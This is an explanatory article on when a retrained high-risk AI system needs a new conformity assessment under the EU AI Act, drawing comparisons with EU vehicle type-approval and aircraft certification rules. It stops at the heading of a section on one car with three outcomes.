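# When a retrained AI system needs a new conformity assessment: what vehicle and aircraft approval rules can teach

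## What an approval covers and why a change can reopen it

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, treats some AI systems as high-risk, including systems for hiring, education and law enforcement and systems that keep certain products safe. Before selling such a system in the EU, a company must complete a conformity assessment, in which it shows, alone or with an outside body, that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Cars and aircraft have gone through comparable checks for decades, and their regulators have worked out in some detail what happens to an approval when the manufacturer changes the design. AI providers face the same problem more often, since many change their products every few months.

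Suppose that in 2028 a company sells software that ranks job applications. (The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the duties for hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.) The company assessed the software before launch. A year later it retrains the software by refitting the underlying model to 200,000 newer applications. The program code, the screens and the advertised use stay the same, but some candidates who would have ranked near the top now rank near the bottom. Is last year's assessment still valid?

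Under the AI Act, a retrained system needs a new conformity assessment if the retraining is a "substantial modification", as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The definition leaves much open to interpretation, and by late November 2026 the European Commission had not published its promised guidelines on it. It therefore makes sense to look for worked answers in vehicle and aircraft law, provided one is clear about what an approval covers in those fields.

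### Approving a type

Authorities approve types of vehicle because they could not crash-test every car that leaves a factory. The manufacturer then builds as many units of an approved type as it likes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the main EU law on vehicle approval, separates these two steps. In type approval, an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component satisfies the applicable rules. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it produces, stating that the vehicle matches the approved type. In a separate procedure, individual vehicle approval, the authority certifies one particular vehicle.

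The manufacturer's certificate is only a comparison between a unit and a type, so it is useful only if the type has been defined in writing. EU vehicle law defines a type as a group of vehicles that share at least the features listed in an annex, and the group may contain several variants and versions. Two cars can differ in many respects and still belong to one type, because a difference in a feature the legislator did not list does not by itself make a new type.

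Aircraft rules define the approved thing more fully. In EASA's *21.A.11 Scope*, the chapter on type certificates in the rules that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies, the "type design" has four parts:

- the drawings and specifications that define the product's configuration and design features;
- information on materials, processes and methods of manufacture and assembly;
- the approved limitations that operators must observe to keep the aircraft airworthy;
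- any other data that make it possible to judge, by comparison, whether later products of the same type are airworthy.

The last item means that the designer has to hand over both a description of the aircraft and the means of comparing later aircraft with it. A type certificate covers only the design. The textbook chapter in GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness* explains that it does not authorise anyone to operate an aircraft, which requires a separate airworthiness certificate.

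Obtaining such a certificate takes a lot of work. EASA requires at least 300 hours of flying to show that an aircraft is reliable if its turbine engines are of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours for most other aircraft. Understandably, manufacturers do not want to repeat this after every alteration, and regulators do not insist on it. Whether earlier tests still apply can be in doubt even before the certificate is issued, because designs keep changing during testing. In its guidance, EASA tells the applicant to compare the final design with the one it tested and to analyse any differences. If the earlier results no longer represent the final aircraft, the applicant may have to run the test again.

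Checking units of software against the approved type is trivial because every copy of a program is identical. Comparing versions is harder because it is much less obvious what the type is. If the program code defines it, the retrained hiring software is the same type as before, but if the exact set of numbers inside the model defines it, every retraining produces a new type. A definition based on purpose and measured performance would fall somewhere between the two, and applying it would require testing.

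The 2026 amendments to the AI Act applied the word "type" to AI systems. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply have a grace period. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation) that this period runs by "type and model". Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it may keep selling others of the same type and model as long as the design remains unchanged. That works well for mass-produced devices, but the recital does not indicate whether new training data amount to a new design.

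### Three routes to the market

In the EU, a manufacturer may not sell a type of vehicle or aircraft until a public authority has examined the evidence and issued a certificate. For vehicles, testing laboratories do much of the practical work. The authority can refuse or withdraw the certificate. When the design changes, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement to amend the certificate.

Most other products in the EU, from toys to lifts, follow a different route, which the AI Act also uses. The manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Jacobs and colleagues trace this arrangement to a common framework for EU product law, which has eight standard assessment procedures, or modules, lettered A to H. In some modules the manufacturer checks its own work, while others involve a notified body, a testing or certification organisation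 that a member state has appointed for the task.

For AI systems, the choice of procedure depends on why the system is high-risk. Providers of systems for hiring, education and law enforcement use internal control, without a notified body. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If the AI system is part of a product such as a medical device, the provider follows the procedure for that product. Many products that contain AI need none of these procedures. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give smart home appliances as an example of systems that often don't meet the conditions for being high-risk.

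American road vehicles come to market by self-certification. According to NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook from the US road safety regulator, the government neither issues type approvals nor certifies any vehicle. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the law obliges it to use "reasonable care" in doing so. Control comes afterwards. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests since 1968, and a manufacturer whose vehicles turn out to be defective must notify the owners and provide a remedy. (American aircraft are another matter, since they need a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration.)

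An American carmaker that alters its brakes therefore has no approval to reopen; it only has to be able to certify the cars it builds from then on. A European carmaker may have to go back to the authority. The provider of the hiring software falls between the two. A change can invalidate its assessment, as in Europe's vehicle system, but the provider carried out that assessment itself and will normally judge whether the change was big enough to matter. Critics of the AI Act, as Jacobs and colleagues report, have objected to leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers; internal control does not involve any outside body, even a private one.

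### Four questions for any change rule

Whatever the route, anyone drafting a rule on changes has to settle what the baseline is, which changes count, how much the manufacturer must show again, and who decides.

The baseline is the version that the new one is compared with. It could be the version the authority originally approved or the one currently on sale. The choice matters because small losses can add up. If the hiring software loses half a percentage point of accuracy for older applicants at each retraining, no version will look much worse than the one before it. After ten retrainings the loss is five points, but only a comparison with the original will show it.

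Whether a change reopens an approval can depend on what the manufacturer altered or on what the alteration does. A list of protected features is easy to apply, and a manufacturer can check it before starting work, but it may catch harmless changes and miss dangerous ones. A test based on effects, such as whether safety suffers, is closer to what regulators care about. But somebody has to find out the effects first, sometimes by doing much of the testing that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

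When a change reopens an approval, the rule may require new evidence only for the parts that the change affects, or it may require a complete new assessment. It must also specify which version of the requirements the altered product has to meet. Requirements get stricter over time, so a manufacturer that can have an altered product assessed against the rules of fifteen years ago has a strong reason to keep altering the old product instead of designing a new one.

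Somebody must first classify the change, and somebody must then approve it. The manufacturer, an outside body or the authority can make either decision. A strict approval procedure does little good if the manufacturer can avoid it by classifying the change as trivial.

### How an AI system changes

Most current AI systems contain a model, which is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For the hiring software, the formula can be written as y = f(x, w), where x is a job application, y is its score, f is the structure of the calculation and w stands for all the weights. In training, a computer goes through many examples and adjusts w step by step until the scores come close to the desired ones. The weights hold what the system has "learned", and the rest of the program (the screens, the database, the instructions to users) is separate from the model.

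In these terms there are four kinds of change to keep apart:

- Retraining keeps f and computes a new w from new or refreshed data.
- Fine-tuning starts from the existing w and continues training, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset, for example applications for nursing posts.
- Model replacement puts a different model in the same place, so that both f and w are new, while the screens and the advertised purpose may stay the same.
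- Continued learning in use means that w keeps moving after the sale as the system takes in new cases. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* reproduces, allows for this with the phrase "adaptiveness after deployment".

How much of the model each of these changes alters is a poor guide to how much its behaviour will change. Retraining can change practically every weight and leave the scores almost the same. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can noticeably shift behaviour, even in cases unrelated to those examples. An engineer who replaces a brake disc can say with some confidence which approval tests the new part affects, and can rule out the headlamp tests. A model's weights cannot be divided by function as reliably, so after retraining the provider has to measure accuracy, robustness and bias to learn whether they have changed. It is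 easier to rule out an effect on requirements that do not depend on the weights, such as keeping logs.

Continued learning raises a further difficulty because a system that adjusts itself every day has no point at which the provider decides to release a new version. For the other three changes, a rule can attach a duty to that decision. For continued learning, an assessor would have to approve the learning process and its limits in advance.

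### Why vehicle and aircraft law is only an analogy

The AI Act mostly does not govern the AI systems inside cars and aircraft, so the two bodies of law remain largely separate. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two groups. Section A contains laws that follow the common CE-marking framework, such as those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, including motor vehicles, tractors, motorcycles, ships' equipment and railways.

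Under Article 2(2), almost none of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems in Section B products. In the version that the European Parliament and Council adopted in 2026, only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to these systems. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) also apply once the sectoral law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. Article 43(4), which requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, is not among them, so a carmaker that retrains its lane-keeping system does not have to determine whether it has made a substantial modification under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues confirm that no conformity assessment under the Act currently applies to vehicles.

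The high-risk requirements reach these sectors indirectly. Under *Article 109* of the AI Act, the Commission must ensure that the requirements are "taken into account" when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components under the EU regulation on vehicle safety. *Article 108* uses the same wording for civil aviation. This duty is modest, and Recital 49 adds that the Commission is to act without interfering with the sectors' existing governance, assessment and enforcement arrangements. The duty also covers only Section 2 of Chapter III, which contains the substantive requirements. The rule on substantial modification is in Article 43, outside that section, so the Commission could copy every requirement into vehicle law without having to copy that rule.

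Section B includes the civil aviation regulation only as far as it concerns the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft, so an AI component in an airliner does not appear to become high-risk through that entry. Its only link to the AI Act is Article 108, which originally amended six provisions of the aviation regulation. The 2026 amendments added the same paragraph to seven more, which the legislators described as a technical correction to ensure the requirements are fully covered.

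EU lawmakers made a larger change for machinery, which they moved from Section A to Section B because applying two sets of rules together might lead to overlaps. Before that, makers of high-risk AI systems in machines were due to come under the whole AI Act, including its rules on substantial modification. The Commission must now write the Act's requirements into the machinery regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. This obligation is firmer than the one for cars and aircraft because it has a deadline and the new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements and give a consistent level of protection. The provisions the Commission must carry over include those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, but again not Article 43.

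Jacobs and colleagues point out that the machinery regulation already requires third-party assessment for machinery and components that ensure safety functions and whose behaviour is wholly or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning.

Neither the provider of the hiring software nor a market surveillance authority can therefore cite vehicle or aircraft law as authority on whether the software needs a new assessment. Solutions from those fields are persuasive under the AI Act only where the reasons for them also apply to a retrained model. The carmaker with the lane-keeping system, however, is directly bound by vehicle approval law.

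## The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modification

The provider of the hiring software has to look for its answer in the wording and history of the AI Act, because nobody has had to apply the relevant provisions yet and there are no decisions or judgments to consult. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after one, and Article 25 sets out who is responsible when someone other than the original provider made the change. The high-risk rules do not start to apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

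### The definition

The 2026 amendments left the definition as it was, as a reader can check in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act. A change is a substantial modification if it meets three conditions:

- It is a change to an AI system after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
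- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

"Placing on the market" means the first commercial supply of the system in the EU, and "putting into service" means supplying it for first use or starting to use it oneself. Any work the provider does on the model before then is ordinary development, and the initial assessment has to cover the result.

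Software companies often give a new version to some of their customers and compare the results with the old one. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, discusses this practice in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Such a test could count as research on a future version or as the release of a modified system. If it is a release, the provider may need a new assessment before the test begins. The Act exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 provides a supervised procedure for real-world testing, with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

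The definition also applies only when somebody changes the system. If the labour market shifts while the provider leaves the hiring software alone, the scores may become less accurate without any modification. The provider's duty to monitor the system after sale is meant to catch this. The usual remedy is retraining, which is a change, so the provider must then decide whether it is substantial.

The intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and it depends on promotional material and sales statements as well as on the instructions and technical documentation. A provider can therefore change the purpose without changing the software, for instance by starting to recommend its hiring software for university admissions in its brochures. CERRE suggests that a move from one use in Annex III to another is presumably a substantial modification, but it is less clear whether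 widening a single use is, say from entry-level shop jobs to all jobs. Retraining on newer data of the same kind does not change the purpose, so for most retrained systems the answer depends on whether the retraining affects compliance.

### What it means to affect compliance

The rule makes more sense if a change affects compliance when the old evidence no longer shows that the system complies. The narrowest reading, which counts a change only if the system stops complying, would add little because a provider already may not sell a non-compliant system. It would also make the new assessment too late to be useful. The Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether the requirements have been fulfilled, but the provider would have to know that the system failed before it had to assess it again. Schnurr's reading for CERRE is similar to the broader one. He includes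 changes after which a system meets the requirements to a different degree, such as retraining on new datasets that affects accuracy across subgroups.

Recital 128 is broader than Article 3(23), which applies only when compliance "is affected". The version on the Commission's official help site, the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, requires a new assessment whenever a change occurs that "may affect" a system's compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Any refit of all the weights may affect accuracy, robustness and bias, so practically every retraining would require a new assessment under the recital, whereas the article lets the provider measure the retrained system before deciding whether it needs one.

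The article should prevail over the recital, because the Court of Justice has held that recitals are not binding and cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. The recital may still count against a provider that retrained its system without measuring the effect, since that provider cannot show that compliance was unaffected.

Even measuring a retrained system may not show whether the change affects compliance, because the technical content of the Act's requirements is still unsettled. Suppose the hiring software ranks applicants as accurately as before on average, but its accuracy for applicants over 55 has fallen from 82% to 77%. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no figure. It does require the provider to declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, and if retraining takes the software below that level, the provider can hardly argue that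 compliance is unaffected. For everything else, the provider would normally turn to harmonised standards, the technical specifications that translate EU requirements into testable terms. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament counted only one published standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, which covers quality management.

### Planned changes and scheduled retraining

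The duty in Article 43(4) applies whether the provider intends to distribute the modified system further or the current user keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes to the system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV. That point requires a detailed description of the changes, together with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

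Recital 128 explains "learning" as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. Hiring software that adjusts its weights after every recruiter's decision fits this description. Offline retraining fits much less clearly. For example, a provider might collect applications for a year, retrain the model on its own computers, test it and release the new version each January. The software customers use doesn't learn during use and changes only when the provider replaces it.

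The exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn, which suggests that it does not cover other systems. But the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes every change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment, for any kind of system. The two provisions can be reconciled in at least two ways.

On a restrictive reading, Article 43(4) contains the only exemption for planned changes, since it would be redundant if the definition already exempted all of them. Recital 128 supports this reading because it provides for a new assessment after any change that may affect compliance, except in systems that learn. The January retraining would then need a new assessment whenever it affected compliance, however carefully the provider had planned it. Oddly, a system that adjusts itself in the field would get easier treatment than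 one whose provider tests each version before releasing it.

On a permissive reading, the words "not foreseen or planned" apply literally to all systems, whereas the restrictive reading in effect deletes them from the definition. Annex IV also supports the permissive reading. Point 2(f) requires providers of high-risk systems generally to describe pre-determined changes "where applicable", and there would be little reason to require this for non-learning systems if the changes had no legal effect. The exemption in Article 43(4) still has a function on this reading. The provider of a system that changes daily can foresee the range of changes but not each particular change, and the exemption confirms that fixing the range in advance is enough.

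The permissive reading seems better because it gives every provision an effect and avoids the odd consequence. CERRE also leans towards it, arguing that routine changes over a system's life should generally stay outside the regime. But the reading is not certain, and a provider that relies on it bears the risk until the Commission or a court settles the question.

Even then, a sentence in the documentation such as "we retrain every January" would probably not be enough. The provider must have foreseen or planned the change in the conformity assessment itself. That assessment is a demonstration of compliance, so it covers a change only if it also demonstrates that the changed system will comply. The provider cannot test weights that do not exist yet, but it can fix in advance where the new data will come from, how it will train the model, which tests it will run and what results the model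 must achieve before release. The plan for the hiring software might, for example, allow only applications from the same occupations and countries as before, and rule out a release if accuracy for any age group falls more than two points below the level in the original assessment. The software in the earlier example, which lost five points for applicants over 55, would fall outside this plan.

Providers have an incentive to write such plans broadly. As CERRE points out, the scope of the initial assessment is a strategic choice that determines how much reassessment a provider faces later. The Act sets no explicit limit on breadth, but it sets an implicit one by linking the plan to the demonstration of compliance. A plan that permitted almost any new data and almost any result would be very hard to support with evidence.

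### Where the rule comes from

Recital 128 presents substantial modification as an established notion of EU product law. Its usual source is the Blue Guide, a 2022 Commission notice on how to apply EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide's test, as Schnurr sets it out in the CERRE paper, a modified product counts as a new product if it meets three conditions: its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and someone makes the product available or, where relevant, puts it into service.

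The Blue Guide's test is narrower than the AI Act's because all three of its criteria must be met. A new purpose matters under the Blue Guide only if it brings a new hazard or more risk, whereas an unplanned new purpose is enough under Article 3(23). The part of the AI Act's definition that deals with compliance does not mention an increase in risk either. If retraining made the hiring software more accurate for every group of applicants, the Blue Guide would not treat it as a new product, but the change could still be a substantial modification under the AI Act, because the word "affected" can cover improvements as well as losses. More often, retraining raises average accuracy but makes results worse for some group, and the risk to that group has then increased under either test.

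Two further rules in the Blue Guide would reduce the work for AI providers. The guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance with the applicable requirements. After a substantial modification, the manufacturer also need not repeat tests or write new documentation for aspects that the modification did not affect. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment and does not provide for a partial one. If the Blue Guide's approach applies, the provider of the retrained hiring software would test accuracy, robustness and bias again and could keep its earlier evidence on logging. The Blue Guide is not binding, but Recital 128 uses the general product-law notion of substantial modification, so a provider has good grounds for relying on the guide.

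Two recent EU laws contain their own binding definitions of substantial modification. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers both digital and physical modifications. A modification counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures, such as guards that require changes to its safety control system. This is the most demanding of the tests, and it would be hard to apply to hiring software, which has no equivalent of a guard.

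The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, is much closer to the AI Act. Its definition of substantial modification has the same two alternatives, an effect on compliance or a modified purpose, but omits the words about changes the provider foresaw or planned. The Commission brings back a similar idea in its draft guidance on software updates, which Schnurr describes for CERRE. Under the draft, an update is substantial rather than routine if it introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The factors include new threat vectors, new attack scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks, and the draft gives worked examples of both kinds of update.

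| | Does it exclude planned changes? | What effect must the change have? | Is a new purpose enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes | An effect on compliance | Yes |
| Blue Guide | Yes, if the risk assessment foresaw them | A different hazard or more risk | No |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | A new hazard or more risk, and a need for new protective measures | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not in the definition; the draft guidance excludes anticipated risks | An effect on compliance with cybersecurity requirements | Yes |

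In its cybersecurity guidance, the Commission applies a definition based on compliance as a test of whether a change creates unanticipated risk. If it did the same for the AI Act, retraining that created no risks beyond those the provider had already assessed would not need a new conformity assessment. Schnurr thinks the method is worth copying, but cautions that the same thresholds cannot be used because the AI Act's requirements extend well beyond security.

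### Who decides, and who becomes the provider

Hiring software is assessed under internal control, so the provider decides whether its own changes are substantial and, if one is, repeats the assessment itself. Article 17 requires written procedures for managing modifications, so an inspector should at least find a record, but a market surveillance authority sees the decision only if it has a reason to check.

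Providers of biometric systems that use a notified body have less freedom. Under Annex VII, they must inform that body of any intended change that "could affect" compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. A possible effect therefore obliges the provider to report the change but does not automatically lead to a new assessment. This fits the view that Article 3(23) requires an actual effect, despite the discrepancy with the recital. Internal control has no equivalent of the supplement, so a provider of hiring software must choose between a new assessment and doing nothing, and doing nothing costs less.

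Under Article 44, a certificate issued by a notified body is valid for at most five years for systems in Annex I products and four years for Annex III systems. The notified body can extend it only after a reassessment, so someone outside the company will eventually review the system again, even if every change has been small. An internal-control assessment, however, has no expiry date. The provider of the hiring software could retrain it every year for a decade, conclude each time that the change was not substantial, and never have to repeat the assessment.

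Customers often change a system themselves. A supermarket chain may buy the hiring software and fine-tune it on its own personnel records. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer (the organisation that uses the system) or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. If the supermarket's fine-tuning counted as a substantial modification, the supermarket would have all the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment, and the original company would no longer be the provider of that system.

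Whether this happens depends on what the original company planned. The definition refers to the initial assessment "carried out by the provider", so a supermarket does not make a substantial modification if the company assessed customer fine-tuning in advance and the supermarket stays within the limits the company set. If the company's assessment did not cover customer fine-tuning, the supermarket takes over the company's legal position once its fine-tuning affects compliance. Few retailers are equipped for that role, and some may not notice they have taken it on.

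A new provider would struggle to assess a system that another company built unless that company helps. The Act already required the initial provider to cooperate, and the 2026 amendments specified what this includes. Where relevant, the initial provider must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. For a retrained model, the failure modes are probably the most valuable, since the new provider can use them to decide where to test first.

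The initial provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exception makes sense for a general chatbot that a customer turns into a recruiting tool. It fits badly where the system was high-risk from the start, as the hiring software was, and a provider of such software probably cannot use it to avoid cooperating. CERRE also notes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell the initial provider about a modification. The initial provider might therefore go on believing it is responsible for the system after legal responsibility has passed to someone else.

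Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how most Annex III systems will affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must update the assessment when they consider that one of its elements, such as the specific risks to the people affected, is out of date. A city council that uses the hiring software may therefore have to update its assessment after a retraining, even if the provider has rightly concluded that no new conformity assessment is necessary.

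### Systems sold before the rules apply

Older systems come under a different test. Under Article 111(2), their grace period lasts until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". If hiring software sold before 2 December 2027 is changed in this way, its provider has to meet the high-risk requirements for the first time, possibly with a model whose original training data it never documented. This is a heavier burden than repeating an assessment, which the provider of a newer system has to do after a substantial modification.

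The Act does not define significant changes in design. Recital 177 of the original Act equates them in substance with substantial modifications, but the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment, and an older system has never had one. One reading is that the provider of an older system can never rely on this exclusion, so any retraining that affects the matters covered by the high-risk requirements could end the grace period. Another is that some earlier document can substitute for the missing assessment. One could also argue that new weights are not a new "design" if the structure of the model and the training procedure stay the same. Each reading gives a different result for an annual retraining in 2028, and a cautious provider has a reason to stop updating an old model, even one that is getting less accurate.

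### The missing guidelines

The Commission is legally required to develop guidelines on the practical implementation of the provisions on substantial modification, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*. It has started with a different topic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, cover which systems count as high-risk. They missed their original deadline of 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*. On 24 November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments among the latest developments, but did not report any guidelines on substantial modification.

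Schnurr's paper of June 2026 is the most detailed proposal for what they should contain. CERRE says the series it belongs to received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The paper states that the views are the author's own and that these companies bear no responsibility for its contents. Still, companies that update software constantly have an interest in a high threshold, which is relevant when weighing Schnurr's arguments for one.

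He would begin with general criteria, under which a change is likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that create new or heightened risks, or if it significantly affects either how well the system performs its task or properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Numerical thresholds could make the criteria more predictable where they are feasible. Article 3(23) does not contain the word "significantly". Some threshold of significance is probably unavoidable, since no two training runs give exactly the same results, but the Commission would have to justify it as an interpretation of "affected".

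CERRE's second proposal is a list of the layers at which changes occur: the model itself (fine-tuning, for example), the surrounding system (new tools or data sources, revised standing instructions to the model), the safeguards (filters and safety thresholds) and the organisation (human oversight, responsibility for monitoring). Such a list would remind providers that they can alter a system's risks without retraining anything, for instance by loosening a filter. They could not use it to identify substantial changes, because harmless and harmful changes can occur at every layer. Changes at the organisational layer may also fall outside the legal wording. If an employer halves the number of recruiters who check the software's rankings, human oversight gets weaker, but it is debatable whether the employer has made a "change to an AI system".

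Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, as existing guidance for medical device software does. He wants engineers and product teams, as well as lawyers, to be able to use the guidelines. For most providers, which list includes retraining on new data will matter more than the general criteria.

Schnurr also concedes that a lenient approach to individual updates could undermine the rule, and he suggests checking periodically whether a series of small changes has added up to a substantial one. The definition does not specify which earlier version to compare the new one with, and it refers to the initial assessment only to establish whether the provider foresaw the change. Suppose the guidelines treated a loss of more than two percentage points of accuracy for any age group as substantial. Hiring software that loses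 half a point for older applicants at each retraining would cross that threshold at the fifth retraining if the provider compared it with the version originally assessed, but never if the provider compared each version only with the one before. For systems under internal control, whose assessments never expire, a periodic check would be the only scheduled comparison with the version originally assessed. CERRE's paper does not propose an interval or name anyone to carry out the check, and Schnurr adds that the Commission should weigh its benefits against the extra compliance burden.

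## EU vehicle type approval: revision, extension or new approval

A carmaker in the EU reports a change to an approved vehicle type to the authority that granted the approval, and the authority decides whether to amend the approval or ask for a new one. The authority works from a list of features that the legislator drew up in advance. The provider of the hiring software has no such list and, under internal control, no authority to consult. The vehicle rules are therefore a useful model of a more settled system, and the long litigation over Volkswagen's diesel cars can help identify its weaknesses.

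### Type, variant and version

The features that vehicles of one type must share appear in *PART B Criteria for types of vehicle, variants and versions*, which belongs to Annex I of Regulation (EU) 2018/858. The annex divides each type into variants and each variant into versions. For passenger cars, the main features at each level are these:

- Cars of the same type have the same manufacturer and the same design and assembly of the essential parts of the body structure.
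- Cars of the same variant also have the same number of side doors, the same energy supply (combustion engine, electric motor or other), the same number and arrangement of cylinders, and the same number of axles, powered axles and steered axles.
- Cars of the same version also match in maximum laden mass, engine capacity, maximum power, fuel, number of seats, noise level, exhaust emission level (such as Euro 5 or Euro 6), CO2 emissions and energy consumption.

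The list for the type itself is short. A petrol car and an electric car can belong to one type if they share a body structure, because a difference in energy supply only makes them separate variants. A saloon and a coupé, whose body structures partly differ, may also count as one type if the manufacturer supplies evidence that they have the same floor and the same structure in front of the windscreen.

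The list of features that distinguish one type from another differs by vehicle category. A different number of axles makes a lorry a different type, but makes a car only a different variant of the same type. Single-deck and double-deck buses are always different types. The legislator chose the features for each category rather than seeking a general measure of how different two vehicles are.

Manufacturers must give each combination of the listed features its own code of up to 75 characters, with separate parts for the type, variant and version. Two cars with the same code therefore have the same listed features. Software is not one of these features, but it affects some of the listed values, notably maximum power and CO2 emissions, so a manufacturer that reprograms an engine to deliver more power creates a new version. New software for braking, steering or exhaust cleaning, however, can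 leave the code unchanged, which is one reason UN Regulation 156 later introduced separate software identifiers.

### How the authority classifies a change

Articles 33 to 35 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* govern changes to an approved vehicle type. When an authority approves a type, it compiles an information package containing the manufacturer's description of the vehicle and the test reports. The manufacturer must then inform the authority without delay of any change to the particulars in this package, even one it considers harmless. The AI Act's duty to inform a notified body is narrower because it depends on the change's possible effect.

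However, the duty to report covers only changes to recorded particulars, so a manufacturer can change how a part of the vehicle behaves without reporting it if that behaviour was never recorded. The regulation now expressly makes the "extended documentation package" part of the record. In it, manufacturers describe, among other things, the strategies their software uses to control emissions.

Once it knows of a change, the authority has three options:

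| Outcome | Condition | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The recorded particulars have changed, but the vehicle still complies and no inspection or test needs repeating | Reissues the affected pages, marked with the date and the nature of the change |
| Extension | The recorded particulars have changed, and further inspections or tests are necessary, information on the certificate itself has changed, or new requirements have become applicable | Issues an updated certificate with the next extension number and the reason for the extension |
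| New approval | An extension cannot cover the changes | Refuses to amend the approval and asks the manufacturer to apply for a new one |

The three grounds for an extension have little in common. Deciding whether tests are needed takes engineering judgement. A change to the certificate is a formality. For example, if the certificate names the assembly plant, moving production to another plant requires an extension even if the cars are identical. New requirements come from the legislator, and the authority can ignore them if they are technically irrelevant to the type.

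The authority decides which inspections or tests the manufacturer has to repeat for an extension, as the regulation does not specify them. It amends the approval if the results show that the type still meets the requirements. A new exhaust system would normally require new noise and emissions tests, while the seat belt results would remain valid.

The repeated tests compare the vehicle with the legal requirements, not with its predecessor, which limits how far a series of small changes can go. A Euro 5 diesel car, for example, may emit 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory test. If the car emitted 120 milligrams when the authority approved it, later changes can raise the figure step by step to 180, but any further increase would fail the test. The AI Act sets no such limit for the accuracy of the hiring software. Vehicle law also leaves a gap, because an authority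 that treats each change as a revision repeats no tests and so could miss a gradual deterioration that a single measurement would reveal.

Articles 33 and 34 do not define the changes that an extension cannot cover. These can mostly be worked out from the definition of a type, since a vehicle that lacks one of the type features does not belong to that type. Manufacturers can therefore often tell at the design stage whether they will need a new approval. The authority has most of its discretion in deciding between a revision and an extension, where it has to judge whether the change requires further testing.

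One approval can last through many changes. The Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht (2023), the administrative court that heard the Volkswagen case described below, lists the approvals for one model, the Golf Plus with a two-litre diesel engine. The approval for the whole car was at extension 14 for the first generation of the engine, which the authority approved in 2008 and 2009, and at extension 25 for the second generation in 2011. The emissions system has a separate approval, which received a new number for the second generation instead of an extension. The European Union's regulation lets a manufacturer combine separate approvals for a car's systems and components into an approval of the whole vehicle, so the same engineering change can lead to a new approval for a system and only an extension for the car.

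### One car, three outcomes

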